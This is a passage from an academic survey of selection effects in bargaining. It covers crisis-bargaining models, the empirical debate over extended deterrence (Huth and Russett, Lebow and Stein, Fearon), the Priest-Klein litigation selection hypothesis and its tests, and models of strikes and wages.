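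The general result also assumes that a dispute ends either in war or in a settlement whose value does not depend on anyone's private information. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add measures short of war, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes, which they call "hassling". In one of their examples, a challenger does something that harms a defender, who can accept it, hassle the challenger or go to war. Accepting is worth 0 to the defender, and the value of the other options depends on whether the defender is weak or strong, which only the defender knows.

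| Defender | Value of hassling | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.1 | War |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.2 | Hassling |

The strong defender would do better in a war than the weak one, but it is so much better at hassling that it doesn't need a war, so only the weak defender fights. If hassling were impossible, both would fight.

This reverses the direction of the selection effect. If the two kinds of defender are equally common, the average war value is 0.15 in the population but 0.1 among those who fight. An observer who has learned that fighters tend to be more resolved than average, and therefore lowers her estimate of the population average, will increase her error.

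The short proof above fails here because V no longer cancels. An outcome short of war is worth more to a party that is good at hassling, so two parties that behave identically do not get the same value from it. Kenkel and Schram work out when stronger types are still at least as likely to fight. This holds if the things that make a state better at war make it worse at hassling. A leader who privately expects a war to rally domestic support might be in this position, since sanctions would not have the same effect. If the same things help with both, stronger types are at least as likely to fight when their advantage lies mainly in war, and no more likely to when it lies mainly in hassling.

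Kenkel and Schram's historical example is Israel's response to discovering in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence, and it had a secret electronic way to disable Syria's air defences. In a model with only war and peace, both facts would make war more likely. Israel instead used this capability to carry out a limited air strike that destroyed a critical part of the nuclear programme.

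Preparing for war changes the balance of forces as well as sending a message. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev finds that powerful states can therefore use military moves to get better terms while reducing the risk of war, whereas other threats get them better terms only by raising that risk. Military moves are expensive because the forces have to be large enough to matter in battle, and a leader who thinks coercion would take too much effort may attack instead.

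The offer model also assumes that B knows its own cost from the start. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a party that can pay to find out how strong it is, for instance through a secret military exercise, without the other side knowing whether it has done so. We can apply this idea to the earlier numbers, C = 0.4 and cA = 0.1. If B does not know its cost, A can demand p + 0.2, which B will just accept if it expects its cost to be average. But because B is so close to refusing, learning its true cost could easily change its decision, and this makes the information valuable to B, worth 0.05 in this example.

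If learning costs more than 0.05, no B learns and nobody fights. If it costs less than about 0.028, every B learns, and the breakdown rate is again 37.5%. Between those values, B learns only some of the time. Just below 0.05, about 80% of B's learn their cost and about 40% of disputes break down. Breakdowns are more common than when every B learns, even though fewer B's have private information, because A demands more when B may not know its own cost.

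Gibilisco and colleagues find the same peak at moderate learning costs in their general model. They show that it can also arise in a second way, when uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war. The proposer then makes a low offer meant for an opponent that has learned it is weak. An opponent that has not investigated its own strength rejects the offer and fights, although it might have accepted had it known more. This opponent has no private information about its strength, except that it never learned how strong it is.

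## Does the record of deterrence crises show the predicted reversal?

Fearon's crisis game predicts that a publicly known alliance will prevent challenges, but that the defender's threats will fail more often in the crises that happen anyway. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had already collected the cases needed to check the second prediction. In each of their 58 crises, the earliest from 1885, one state (the challenger) threatened another (the protégé), and a third (the defender) responded with its own threat. Scholars call this extended immediate deterrence, "extended" because the defender is protecting another state.

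### Thirty-four successes or two

Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in the 58 crises, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the history and accepted only 10 cases as attempts at deterrence, with two successes at most. The two pairs disagreed about how to tell what a government had intended, although, as Fearon points out, they shared a definition of extended immediate deterrence. Both held that it arises when a state contemplates attacking another and a third state commits itself to the target's defence. It succeeds if the challenger holds back because the defender has persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable.

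Huth and Russett classified cases by behaviour. A state counted as a challenger if some of its leaders were considering force and there were visible signs of this, such as public warnings or troop movements. Deterrence failed if the challenger then used force that killed more than about 200 people, or if the defender made substantial concessions under threat. By this rule, Israel deterred Syria in 1970, even though Syrian forces had intervened in Jordan, because the deaths stayed below the threshold.

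Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, objected that such rules could not establish intentions, since governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted documents and historical accounts showing that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender meant to resist. They coded every case themselves, had students code the cases independently, and met with them to settle differences. They also reclassified some crises as compellence, or forcing a state to undo something it has already done. In 1906, for instance, Britain made Turkey withdraw from Taba, in Sinai.

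The two methods led to very different readings of Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946. Lebow and Stein relied on historians who described the pressure as purely diplomatic and found that the Turks had understood it that way. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) cited in reply British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March. They added that Turkish and American opinions about Soviet intentions were irrelevant to whether the Soviet Union had made a threat.

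Even the two remaining successes were in dispute. In 1964 the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus by threatening to suspend economic aid, but Huth and Russett's data covered only military threats. In May 1967 Egypt deterred an Israeli attack on Syria, but Israel attacked Syria in June, and Huth and Russett considered a success of about a week too short to count.

Huth and Russett thought the record supported rational deterrence theory, in which threats work when the challenger believes them and fears the result. Their 1988 statistical model classified 84% of the outcomes correctly, whereas guessing "success" every time would have been right 59% of the time. Lebow and Stein thought the record showed psychological bias. In their account, leaders with a strong motive to challenge become prone to errors of judgement, and so ignore the defender's warning or react violently to it.

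### What the stricter coding leaves out

Fearon argues that rational behaviour would produce the low success rate in the cases Lebow and Stein kept. They removed crises in which the threats were poor evidence of what either side would do. In those crises, the challenger tended to be probing for an easy gain and gave up when it met resistance. The challengers in the remaining crises expected resistance and went ahead.

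The earlier example with 300 potential challengers in each population shows how large this effect can be. Across the two populations, 190 challengers met resistance and 30 of them backed down, a success rate of 16%. A scholar who excluded the softer defenders' threats as unconvincing would have 100 crises and no successes. Keeping only the challengers who meant to fight would leave 160 crises, also with no successes.

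Requiring documentary evidence of a planned attack has a similar effect. A challenger would usually prefer to get what it wants through negotiation, so it has little reason to draw up war plans until it concludes that negotiation will not deliver enough. By then, another warning is unlikely to change its mind. Such evidence therefore tends to come from crises in which the easier opportunities for deterrence have already passed.

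Huth and Russett raised the related objection that restricting the cases to serious challengers is a poor way to find out what makes deterrence succeed, though they accepted that it suits a study of how strong motives distort judgement. They also objected to requiring a defender to demonstrate its resolve before a case counts as deterrence, because this makes a supposed cause of success part of the definition of attempted deterrence.

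The same habit persists in research on larger data sets. Scholars who use the Correlates of War project's list of militarised disputes often keep only disputes with military deaths, to study cases that really could have become wars. The University of Alabama's conflict data project, which covers some 1,900 confrontations, calls this practice "both theoretically and empirically fraught".

The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without the defender's threat. Lebow and Stein thought Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff, which would mean Britain had no attack to deter. Fearon replies that a challenger can gain something without attacking. The protégé might have made concessions if nobody had supported it, and a defender who prevents such concessions has achieved something. In the Munich crisis of 1938, British and French warnings helped dissuade Hitler from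 attacking Czechoslovakia, but the two governments also gave him the Sudetenland. Deterrence succeeded if the aim was to prevent an attack, but failed if it was to prevent concessions. Rational deterrence theory provides no way to choose between these criteria because it covers only the choice between attacking and not attacking.

Fearon's explanation and Lebow and Stein's both fit the low success rate, so the rate is not a reason to prefer either. It is also weaker evidence of a selection effect than it looks, because Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions independently of the outcome. A challenger who went to war leaves better evidence that it intended to attack than one who was dissuaded, so some of the fall from 59% to 20% may come from hindsight. The 10 cases do not clearly favour the psychological explanation either. *Practicing Coercion* re-examined both sides' data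 for conditions that were necessary or sufficient for success, and found that Lebow and Stein's cases supported the core of rational deterrence theory more strongly than its defenders' own evidence did.

### July 1914 and the Venezuelan crisis

Case histories can show whether challengers reasoned as the argument requires. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German backing, threatened Serbia after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Both governments thought Serbia would almost certainly fight. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that a local war against Serbia and a continental war against Russia and France were about equally likely, and that a world war including Britain was possible but less likely. Russia would fight in two of these three outcomes, so he put the chance of Russian intervention at one half or more.

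Fearon compares the effects of each state's signals. Serbia mobilised almost at once and plainly meant to fight, but Austria had already allowed for that. Reports of Russian military preparations, which reached Berlin from 26 July, convinced Bethmann that Russia would probably fight, and he turned to making Russia look responsible for the war. After a warning from Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, arrived on the night of 29 July, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. Grey's warning seems to have influenced German leaders more than the other signals did, even though they found it the least credible and doubted that Britain would fight until it declared war on 4 August, but it came too late to prevent the war.

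This reading depends on why Bethmann changed course. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes the change more to news of Russia's partial mobilisation than to Grey's warning. If he is right, a threat the Germans found highly credible had the effect that Fearon attributes to one they doubted. Fearon sides with the more common view but calls the evidence supportive rather than decisive, partly because it requires guessing what an earlier British warning would have done. He also notes that Grey himself did not know what the British Cabinet and public would accept. German doubts therefore partly reflected real British indecision rather than suspicion of a bluff.

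His other comparison is with the Venezuelan crisis of 1902–03, when Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. German diplomats had consulted Washington beforehand, and the secretary of state, John Hay, had said the United States would regret the use of force but not oppose it, provided nobody took territory. The Americans nevertheless massed warships in the Caribbean, and President Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration.

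Historians still dispute whether Roosevelt delivered a private ultimatum, and Fearon doubts that the American threats were strong evidence of a willingness to fight Germany. The threats still worked, while Russia's more convincing preparations failed to deter Germany in 1914. Fearon argues that Germany chose the Venezuelan dispute expecting no American resistance and had little desire to fight over it, whereas in 1914 it had accepted a serious risk of war from the start. But the two crises also differed in their stakes, their allies and their distance from Germany, and any of these could have affected the outcome. The comparison helps illustrate the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

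### Four signs of a defender's commitment

Fearon's 1994 reanalysis of all 58 crises assumes that a good measure of the defender's interest in the protégé should predict whether the defender fights when its threat has failed. He correlated four such measures, all observable before the crisis, with the defender's decision in the 24 crises where the challenger pressed on, and then with the success of the defender's threat in all 58. The two correlations should have the same sign if commitment simply makes threats more believable, but opposite signs if challengers take commitment into account before they start.

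| Sign of the defender's interest | Correlation with fighting for the protégé (24 crises) | Correlation with successful deterrence (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | .17 | −.12 |
| Contiguity (a shared border or a short stretch of water) | .44 | −.17 |
| Protégé's share of the defender's trade | .45 | .02 |
| Defender's share of the protégé's arms imports | −.20 | .14 |

The signs reverse for alliances, contiguity and arms transfers. For trade, the second correlation falls to about zero without changing sign.

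The pattern is suggestive, but the correlations are weak. With 58 cases, a correlation must be at least about .26 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none in the last column is that large. With 24 cases the threshold is about .40, and only the correlations for contiguity and trade exceed it. If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least three of the four pairs would reverse 31% of the time.

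The first column also has a selection problem. Researchers can observe a defender's decision whether to fight only when the challenger presses on, so these correlations come entirely from failures of immediate deterrence. Nobody knows what the defenders in the 34 successful cases would have done if challengers had pressed on, and the measures might have predicted their choices better or worse than they did in the failures.

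Fearon also ran a regression that controlled for the local military balance, the defender's conduct during the crisis and other factors, and in it alliances had a significant negative effect on success (coefficient −7.27, standard error 3.33). Taken literally, the coefficient means that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,400, which is hard to believe. The regression estimated nine effects from data with only 24 failures, so the extreme figure probably reflects how little information there was about each effect. Signorino and Tarar (2006) later used a model of the deterrence game itself as their statistical model.

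Arms transfers pose another problem. In these data, defenders that armed a protégé were somewhat less likely to fight for it, although one would expect them to care more about it. Fearon suggests that weapons can be an easy substitute for a commitment. Portugal did not fight India for Goa in 1961, Spain did not fight Morocco over Western Sahara in 1975, and the Soviet Union did not fight China for Vietnam in 1979, although the protégé had received many arms in each case. If challengers understood this, they would probe more often where arms transfers were high, and would back down more often when they met resistance. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but it also makes the theory easier to satisfy, because either sign in the first column would fit as long as the second column had the opposite sign. It also rests on a correlation of −.20 in 24 cases.

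Trade is the clearest exception. Defenders with stronger trade ties were more likely to fight, and in the regression their threats were also significantly more likely to succeed. Fearon says this looks like misperception by challengers, who apparently failed to use an available sign that the defender would fight. He is cautious about this conclusion because trade figures are crude compared with what leaders know about a particular opponent. The same caution applies to the results that favour him, because his argument concerns what challengers believed beforehand, and alliances and borders are only rough measures of those beliefs.

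### Power, nuclear weapons and earlier crises

The figures on military strength are more striking. When a minor power challenged a protégé of a major power, the defender's threat worked in 18 of 20 cases. Fearon's paper gives the rate for all other crises as 16 of 34, or 47%, but 38 of the 58 crises remain, so the rate should be 16 of 38, or 42%. The paper uses 38 elsewhere, and its test statistic of 12.4 matches that number. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

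Fearon attributes this to many of these challengers having picked issues over which the defender might not fight. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961 just after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Libya threatened to intervene again in Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and then declined to resist an earlier Libyan advance.

The usual explanation is that these challengers at first misjudged the balance of power. Fearon objects that, if so, some weak states should also have resisted a major power's challenge and later given in. The data contain only one crisis with a major-power challenger and a minor-power defender, between Italy and Turkey in 1911. But every defender in the data was protecting a third party, which weakens his argument. Weak states may rarely do that against strong ones, whether or not they misjudge their own strength.

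The pattern is similar for nuclear weapons. After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 crises, compared with 2 of 9 for defenders without nuclear weapons. Fear of a nuclear attack can't explain much of this difference, since Fearon finds at most two cases, Berlin in 1948 and the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55, in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger. He points instead to the issues at stake. Only 1 of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with 5 of the 9 others. Challengers seem to have confronted nuclear powers mainly over distant interests of doubtful value to those powers.

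But the comparison can't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. All 15 nuclear defenders were major powers, but only 2 of the 9 others were. Nine of the 15 crises are also among the 20 in which a minor power challenged a major one, so the two results partly rest on the same cases. *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010) cites other research in which non-nuclear states showed no special caution towards nuclear opponents, either in starting hostile actions or in escalating them.

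Fearon also looked for direct evidence of what challengers had expected. In the histories of the nuclear cases, he found only one challenger that clearly thought military resistance was likely, North Vietnam in 1964–65, and possibly a second, Guatemala in its 1977 dispute with Britain over Belize. In at least six of the nine other cases, the challenger had thought resistance fairly or quite likely. Challengers' expectations are closer to what the theory is about than borders or alliances are, but this evidence is one scholar's reading of crises whose outcomes he already knew.

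The data also allow a test of Fearon's prediction that immediate deterrence fails more often between old adversaries. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, had concluded that a defender's threat was less likely to work if the defender had backed down or bullied in the previous crisis. Fearon noticed that Huth's regression compared each style of bargaining with having had no previous crisis. When he compared the styles with each other, he found that differences as large as those in the data would arise by chance about one time in three. Having had a previous crisis predicted failure, however the defender had behaved in it.

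Fearon reports failures in 2 of 18 cases without an earlier crisis and 18 of 40 cases with one. These counts contain an error, because they total 20 failures and the data set has 24. If the missing four all had an earlier crisis, the gap in failure rates widens to 11% without one and 55% with one. If none of them did, the gap shrinks to 33% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The regression coefficient of −1.91, with a standard error of 0.97, supports the prediction only narrowly.

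### Challenges that never happened

Testing whether commitment prevents challenges requires data on every case where a challenge could have occurred, including periods when none did. Quackenbush notes that most statistical work has nevertheless studied immediate deterrence, partly because it is hard to decide which periods without a challenge belong in the data. Almost every state wants to deter attacks, but most pairs of states have no realistic opportunity to fight. He proposes studying "politically active" pairs, which do have that opportunity.

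In Benson's (2012) study of alliances from 1816 to 2000, outside states were 18% less likely to start a conflict with a member of an alliance that promised help only if an adversary attacked first. Fearon predicted this effect for general deterrence, even though alliances were negatively correlated with deterrence success within the crises he studied. Benson also found that the association depended on the terms of the alliance. Conflict was 249% more likely when the potential initiator belonged to an unconditional alliance that would help it change the status quo.

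Taken together, Benson's and Fearon's findings show the predicted reversal, but they come from different data and different definitions of an alliance. States also choose their allies, so the 18% may understate what an alliance achieves if states in danger are more likely to seek protection, or overstate it if allies avoid commitments they might have to honour. Scholars still disagree about whether alliances reduce conflict overall.

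Research on reputation has had the same problem. Many sceptics who studied decisions during crises found little sign that leaders judged an opponent by its past behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, argue that this approach biased the results. A state known for backing down may suffer mainly by attracting more challenges, which a study that begins with the challenge will miss. When they examined who started disputes with whom, they found that past behaviour was closely connected with later challenges.

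Quackenbush has also tested perfect deterrence theory, a theory of general deterrence in which a threat is credible only if the state would rather carry it out than back down. He used relative power to estimate each side's chance of winning, and the similarity of states' alliances to estimate how much they valued each outcome. He then calculated what the theory predicted each pair would do, including leaving things as they were, and found that the predictions generally matched the historical record. The test covers peace as well as conflict, but its measure of preferences is again weak, since two governments can have similar allies and still disagree bitterly about a border.

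Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, used new data on crises from 1895 to 1985 and added a third outcome, compromise, for cases like Munich that fall between success and failure. Danilovic designed the hypotheses to allow for challengers' unobservable prior beliefs and found, as the selection argument predicts, that more powerful states were less likely to give in. Of the three outcomes, only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. Studies that classify every crisis as a success or failure may therefore attribute to one of those outcomes an effect that belongs to compromise. Alliances also predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had suggested.

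According to Quackenbush, Danilovic argued that a state's interests in a region predict the outcome of deterrence far better than what it does to demonstrate commitment. If strong regional interests make threats more successful even within crises, that would count against Fearon, because a challenger can see those interests in advance.

Recent work tends to take the selection effect as a starting point. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) used 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 to study how each side's first moves, violent or not, combined with what was already known about that side. A challenger's non-violent moves were less likely to lead to escalation when the challenger was visibly strong and resolved. Opponents were more likely to respond in kind, whether to violence or restraint, when the stakes were low.

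Beardsley and colleagues use this finding to advise states that want to prevail without a war, for example by avoiding violence while making their strength visible. But their data begin once a crisis has started, so the data cannot show whether a state that became known for following this advice would face more or fewer challenges.

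## Do lawsuits and strikes that were not settled differ from those that were?

Courts and labour negotiators keep records of many disputes that ended in agreement, so researchers can compare these with disputes in which bargaining broke down. Data on international crises mostly lack such records. Much of this work responds to a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of legal disputes and, more famously, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will tend to win about half of those cases whatever the legal standard. Later research has supported the first claim much more than the second.

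### Why close cases go to trial

In Priest and Klein's model, a number y measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires, and the plaintiff wins if y reaches the legal standard, y*. Both sides know the standard, but each sees y with a random error. From these estimates the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at Pp, and the defendant puts it at Pd. Let J be the damages at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S their combined cost of settling. No settlement suits both sides when

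Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Priest and Klein assume that the parties go to trial whenever the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by more than the two would together save by settling, and that they settle otherwise. In the earlier offer model with private costs, by contrast, bargaining sometimes broke down even though a deal acceptable to both sides existed.

The same error in judging the facts causes more disagreement about the plaintiff's chance of winning when the case is close to the legal standard. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee 2025) gives an example. A plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the standard gives herself a 50% chance. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower gives her 16%, so they disagree by 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the two sides would put her chance at 2.2% and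 0.1%, and they would disagree by about 2 points. If their combined costs would be higher at trial than in a settlement by 20% of the damages, they would go to trial in the first case and settle in the second.

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) uses a traffic accident to show how the two sides can disagree about who will win when the driver's speed was close to the limit. The limit is 30 miles per hour, and each side may misjudge the speed by 5. If the driver was doing 50, one side may think it was 45 and the other 55, but both expect the driver to lose. If the driver was doing 30, the driver may think it was 25 and the other side 35, so each expects to win.

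Extending the example shows why the win rate at trial may reveal little about the law. Suppose 1,000 accidents happen at speeds spread evenly from 20 to 70 miles per hour, and only cases within a certain number of miles per hour of the speed limit go to trial.

| Speed limit | Plaintiffs' win rate if every case went to trial | Win rate if only cases within 2 mph of the limit do | Win rate if only cases within 20 mph do |
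|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 50 mph | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 50 halves the number of plaintiffs with a winning case. When the parties judge speed accurately, only the cases closest to the limit go to trial. About half of these fall on each side of the limit wherever it is set, so the win rate stays at 50%. Someone who saw only the trials would conclude that the change in the law had no effect, and would also underestimate how many of the original plaintiffs deserved to win. When the parties make larger mistakes, clearer cases also go to trial. The win rate at trial then falls by 17 points, compared with 40 across all cases, so selection hides only part of the change.

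### What follows from the model and what doesn't

Priest and Klein relied on graphs and simulations. A full set of proofs appeared only 32 years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016), which tested each of their claims separately against a generalised version of their model. Lee and Klerman proved that tried cases are unrepresentative, and that if both parties have the same amount at stake, the plaintiff's win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink to zero. This holds for a wide range of distributions of disputes. The win rate approaches a figure below 50% if the defendant has more at stake, and above 50% if the plaintiff does.

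Lee and Klerman found that when the parties judge their cases very accurately, selection always brings the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every case went to trial. When the parties are less accurate, it only sometimes does. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 drivers were speeding, and that many of them were just above the limit. The cases close enough for trial might then include 100 speeding drivers and 60 who kept within the limit. Plaintiffs would win 62.5% of these trials, although they would have won half if every case had gone to trial.

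Priest and Klein thought that real litigation was close to the limiting case because only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges decide many cases without a trial, for example by summary judgment. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and note that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. They add that if the parties made no errors there would be no trials to study, so any real set of trials is some distance from the limit. Priest and Klein's strongest conclusion, that win rates at trial support no inferences about the law, is therefore false under plausible assumptions, as in the last column of the table.

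### When one side knows more than the other

Priest and Klein's model is a divergent expectations model, in which both sides are partly informed and go to trial when they are too optimistic relative to each other. In rival asymmetric information models, one side knows how strong the case is and the other knows only how strong such cases generally are.

Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100, and a trial would cost her $10 and the defendant $30. Only the defendant knows his chance of losing, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the plaintiff can make one final demand, her best choice is $90. A defendant will pay if his expected damages plus trial costs exceed $90, which is true when his chance of losing is above 60%. The other 60% of defendants go to trial, where plaintiffs win 30% of the time, compared with 50% if every case had been tried. If a trial costs the defendant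 $50 instead, only 40% of cases are tried and plaintiffs win 20% of them.

So as trials become rarer in this model, the win rate moves away from 50% and towards the informed side winning every case. The cases that reach court include the defendant's easiest wins, which would have settled in Priest and Klein's model. In both models, tried cases are unrepresentative of all disputes, but the kinds of cases missing from trial are different.

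Klerman and colleagues also examined a model in which both sides have partial, overlapping information and one side makes a final offer. Close cases again go to trial, but the side making the offer wins more than half of them because it can settle most of the cases it would probably lose. A plaintiff who wins 70% of her trials may therefore have a strong bargaining position and a slight advantage on the merits in each case.

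### Evidence from court records

Testing whether tried cases are unusual requires some measure of the merits of the settled ones. Klerman and Lee suggest that the best test may be a 2007 study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims involving an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. This fits asymmetric information, since doctors probably know more than patients about what went wrong. It also fits unequal stakes, because losing in court may also damage a doctor's reputation.

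A second test comes from thirteenth-century England, where judges began taking jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. The parties probably did not expect this at first, so Daniel Klerman could compare verdicts in settled and litigated cases. Klerman and Lee report that juries found defendants guilty in 82% of litigated cases and 37% of settled ones. But they also say that the study found a low win rate for plaintiffs at trial, which fits only if the two figures are reversed. The rates differ greatly either way, but it is unclear from their account which group had the higher one.

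Other evidence suggests little selection. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used confidential statements that New York lawyers file when a case closes. The average settlement was almost the same as the average trial award multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the two had similar distributions. This comparison is a less direct test than the malpractice study, because a settlement reflects bargaining power and the costs both sides avoid as well as the merits, and these influences could offset a difference in merits. Cui and Wang (2017) found a mixed pattern in Chinese lawsuits against government agencies. Cases that had already been through an administrative appeal were much less likely to settle in court, but plaintiffs' win rates hardly differed.

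Without an independent measure of the merits, researchers can compare groups of cases that go to trial at different rates. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, did this with American federal records, grouping cases by judge and type. Plaintiffs won close to half of the trials in groups where few cases were tried, about 10% for example, but win rates varied widely among groups where many were. Waldfogel then estimated the parameters of Priest and Klein's model and concluded that defendants had more at stake in tort cases (claims for injury or other harm), that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, and that outcomes were harder to predict in tort cases. These conclusions depend on the model being right, because the court records did not measure either side's stakes or uncertainty directly.

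In *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, Waldfogel (1998) used the same kind of comparison to test the two theories against each other. As trials became rarer, win rates at trial moved towards 50%, which is what divergent expectations predicts. But in cases that judges decided before trial, one side won most of the time, which suggests asymmetric information early on. Waldfogel argues that early rulings and settlements remove both the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving the uncertain cases for trial. Researchers who look only at trials could therefore miss private information that had mattered earlier in the same disputes.

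Taiwan provides a test under very different conditions, because few cases settle there and the parties have no American-style right to obtain each other's evidence. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel*, kept 476,709 of 798,801 civil cases, mainly those with one party on each side and a claim for a specific sum. Of the cases kept, 24% settled, while plaintiffs won everything they asked for in 53%, part of it in 12% and nothing in 11%. Plaintiffs therefore won at least something in 86% of the cases that judges decided.

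Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by procedure, court level, region, subject and year of filing, and found that groups with higher settlement rates had win rates only slightly closer to 50%. Excluding debt collection, a settlement rate 10 points higher went with a win rate about 1.2 points closer to 50%. They detected no relationship for claims above $75,000. In their 2018 draft, they called the evidence for Priest and Klein's model "strongly suggestive", but in the published version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (2021), they found "at best weak support" for the 50% prediction. The later judgement seems right, although one would expect the prediction to be least accurate when so few cases settle.

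The simpler prediction about costs fit the evidence better. Disputes with more at stake should settle less often, because the savings from avoiding a trial are small compared with the damages. Within each type of procedure in Taiwan, settlement rates fell as stakes rose.

Even these records leave out disputes that nobody took to court. In Taiwan's lower courts, plaintiffs won less often when they claimed more. Chang and Hubbard suggest that this happens because a small claim is worth filing only if it is very likely to succeed, whereas a large one may be worth filing even if it is less likely to succeed. If so, small claims look stronger because the weak ones were never filed, just as firm defenders deterred the less determined challengers in the entry model. This explanation is incomplete, because appeals involve a similar decision but did not show the same pattern. Huang, Chen and Lin (2010),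 in *An Empirical Investigation of Settlement and Litigation*, observed more of this early stage because their data on Taiwanese labour disputes included claims that workers or employers dropped after settlement talks failed. They found that higher stakes made settlement less likely and made a lawsuit more likely once talks had failed.

The theories are still difficult to tell apart. Gelbach (2016) showed that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the patterns of litigation that its rivals predict. Asymmetric information can also produce a 50% win rate, for example if the informed side has only an even chance of winning its best cases. To choose between the theories, a researcher would need to know something about what each side knew, what it had at stake and what a trial would cost it.

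### What strikes can reveal

A strike, unlike a trial, has a length as well as an outcome, and its length may reveal how profitable the firm is. Suppose the firm knows its profitability and the union doesn't. A profitable firm loses more from each day of a strike, so it prefers to settle quickly at a high wage. A less profitable firm can show that its profits are low by enduring a strike. Longer strikes should then end in lower wages, and greater uncertainty about profits should make strikes more common and longer.

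Card (1988), in *Strikes and Wages*, uses a simple model to derive the size of these effects. Suppose each worker's output is worth between $87.50 and $112.50 to the firm, with all values equally likely, and workers could earn $70 elsewhere. If the union is indifferent to risk and makes a single demand, it should ask for $91.25, which the least profitable 15% of firms will refuse. If the range widens to between $85 and $115, the best demand is $92.50 and 25% of firms refuse it, so strikes are two-thirds more common even though the average firm is no less profitable.

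Card tested the theory on Canadian manufacturing contracts from 1964 to 1985, comparing negotiations between the same firm and union over time. He found no systematic relationship between the length of a strike and the wage that followed. This is weak evidence against the theory, because with plausible numbers and a cautious union the model predicts a wage only about 1% lower after the longest strike than after no strike. But strikes became more likely when the prices of an industry's products rose, which the model could not easily explain.

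Economists have proposed several other accounts of what happens during a strike. In *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, Kennan and Wilson (1989) compared three of them with Canadian and American evidence on how often strikes occurred, how long they lasted, how quickly they settled and what wages followed. In a war of attrition, each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first. In screening, the union keeps lowering its demand, and more profitable firms accept earlier. In signalling, the firm delays to show that it cannot pay much.

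All three allow for private information and costly delay, so a researcher who sees only strikes may have trouble choosing between them. In both screening and signalling, for instance, the firms that hold out longest are the least profitable and pay the least. The rate at which strikes end can be ambiguous too. Suppose half of 100 strikes have a 50% chance of ending each week and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first week 30% end, but in the second only 24% of those remaining do, because most of the strikes that ended in the first week were the easier ones to settle. It would look as though the two sides were becoming more stubborn, even though no individual strike had become harder to settle.

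A reform that prevents short strikes can likewise make strikes look worse by raising their average length. If ten strikes last 10 days and ten last 50, the average is 30 days. If the short ones are settled without a strike, the average rises to 50 days, even though there are half as many strikes. Tracy, in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, avoided this problem by also studying unconditional duration, which counts a negotiation without a strike as zero days. The data, from major American negotiations between 1973 and 1977, gave some support to the private-information theory. The answer may also depend on what the strike is about. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* found that a screening model did poorly for strikes over issues other than wages, while a model with elements of attrition best fit strikes over several issues.

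Strikes are also only one form of costly disagreement. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Workers went on strike in 10% of them. In another 47% there was a holdout, in which workers stayed on the job under the expired contract while talks continued. Holdouts can be costly because workers may do no more than the rules require and customers may hesitate to place orders. Strike frequency varied from year to year mainly because the balance between strikes and holdouts changed, while the overall frequency of disputes was much steadier.

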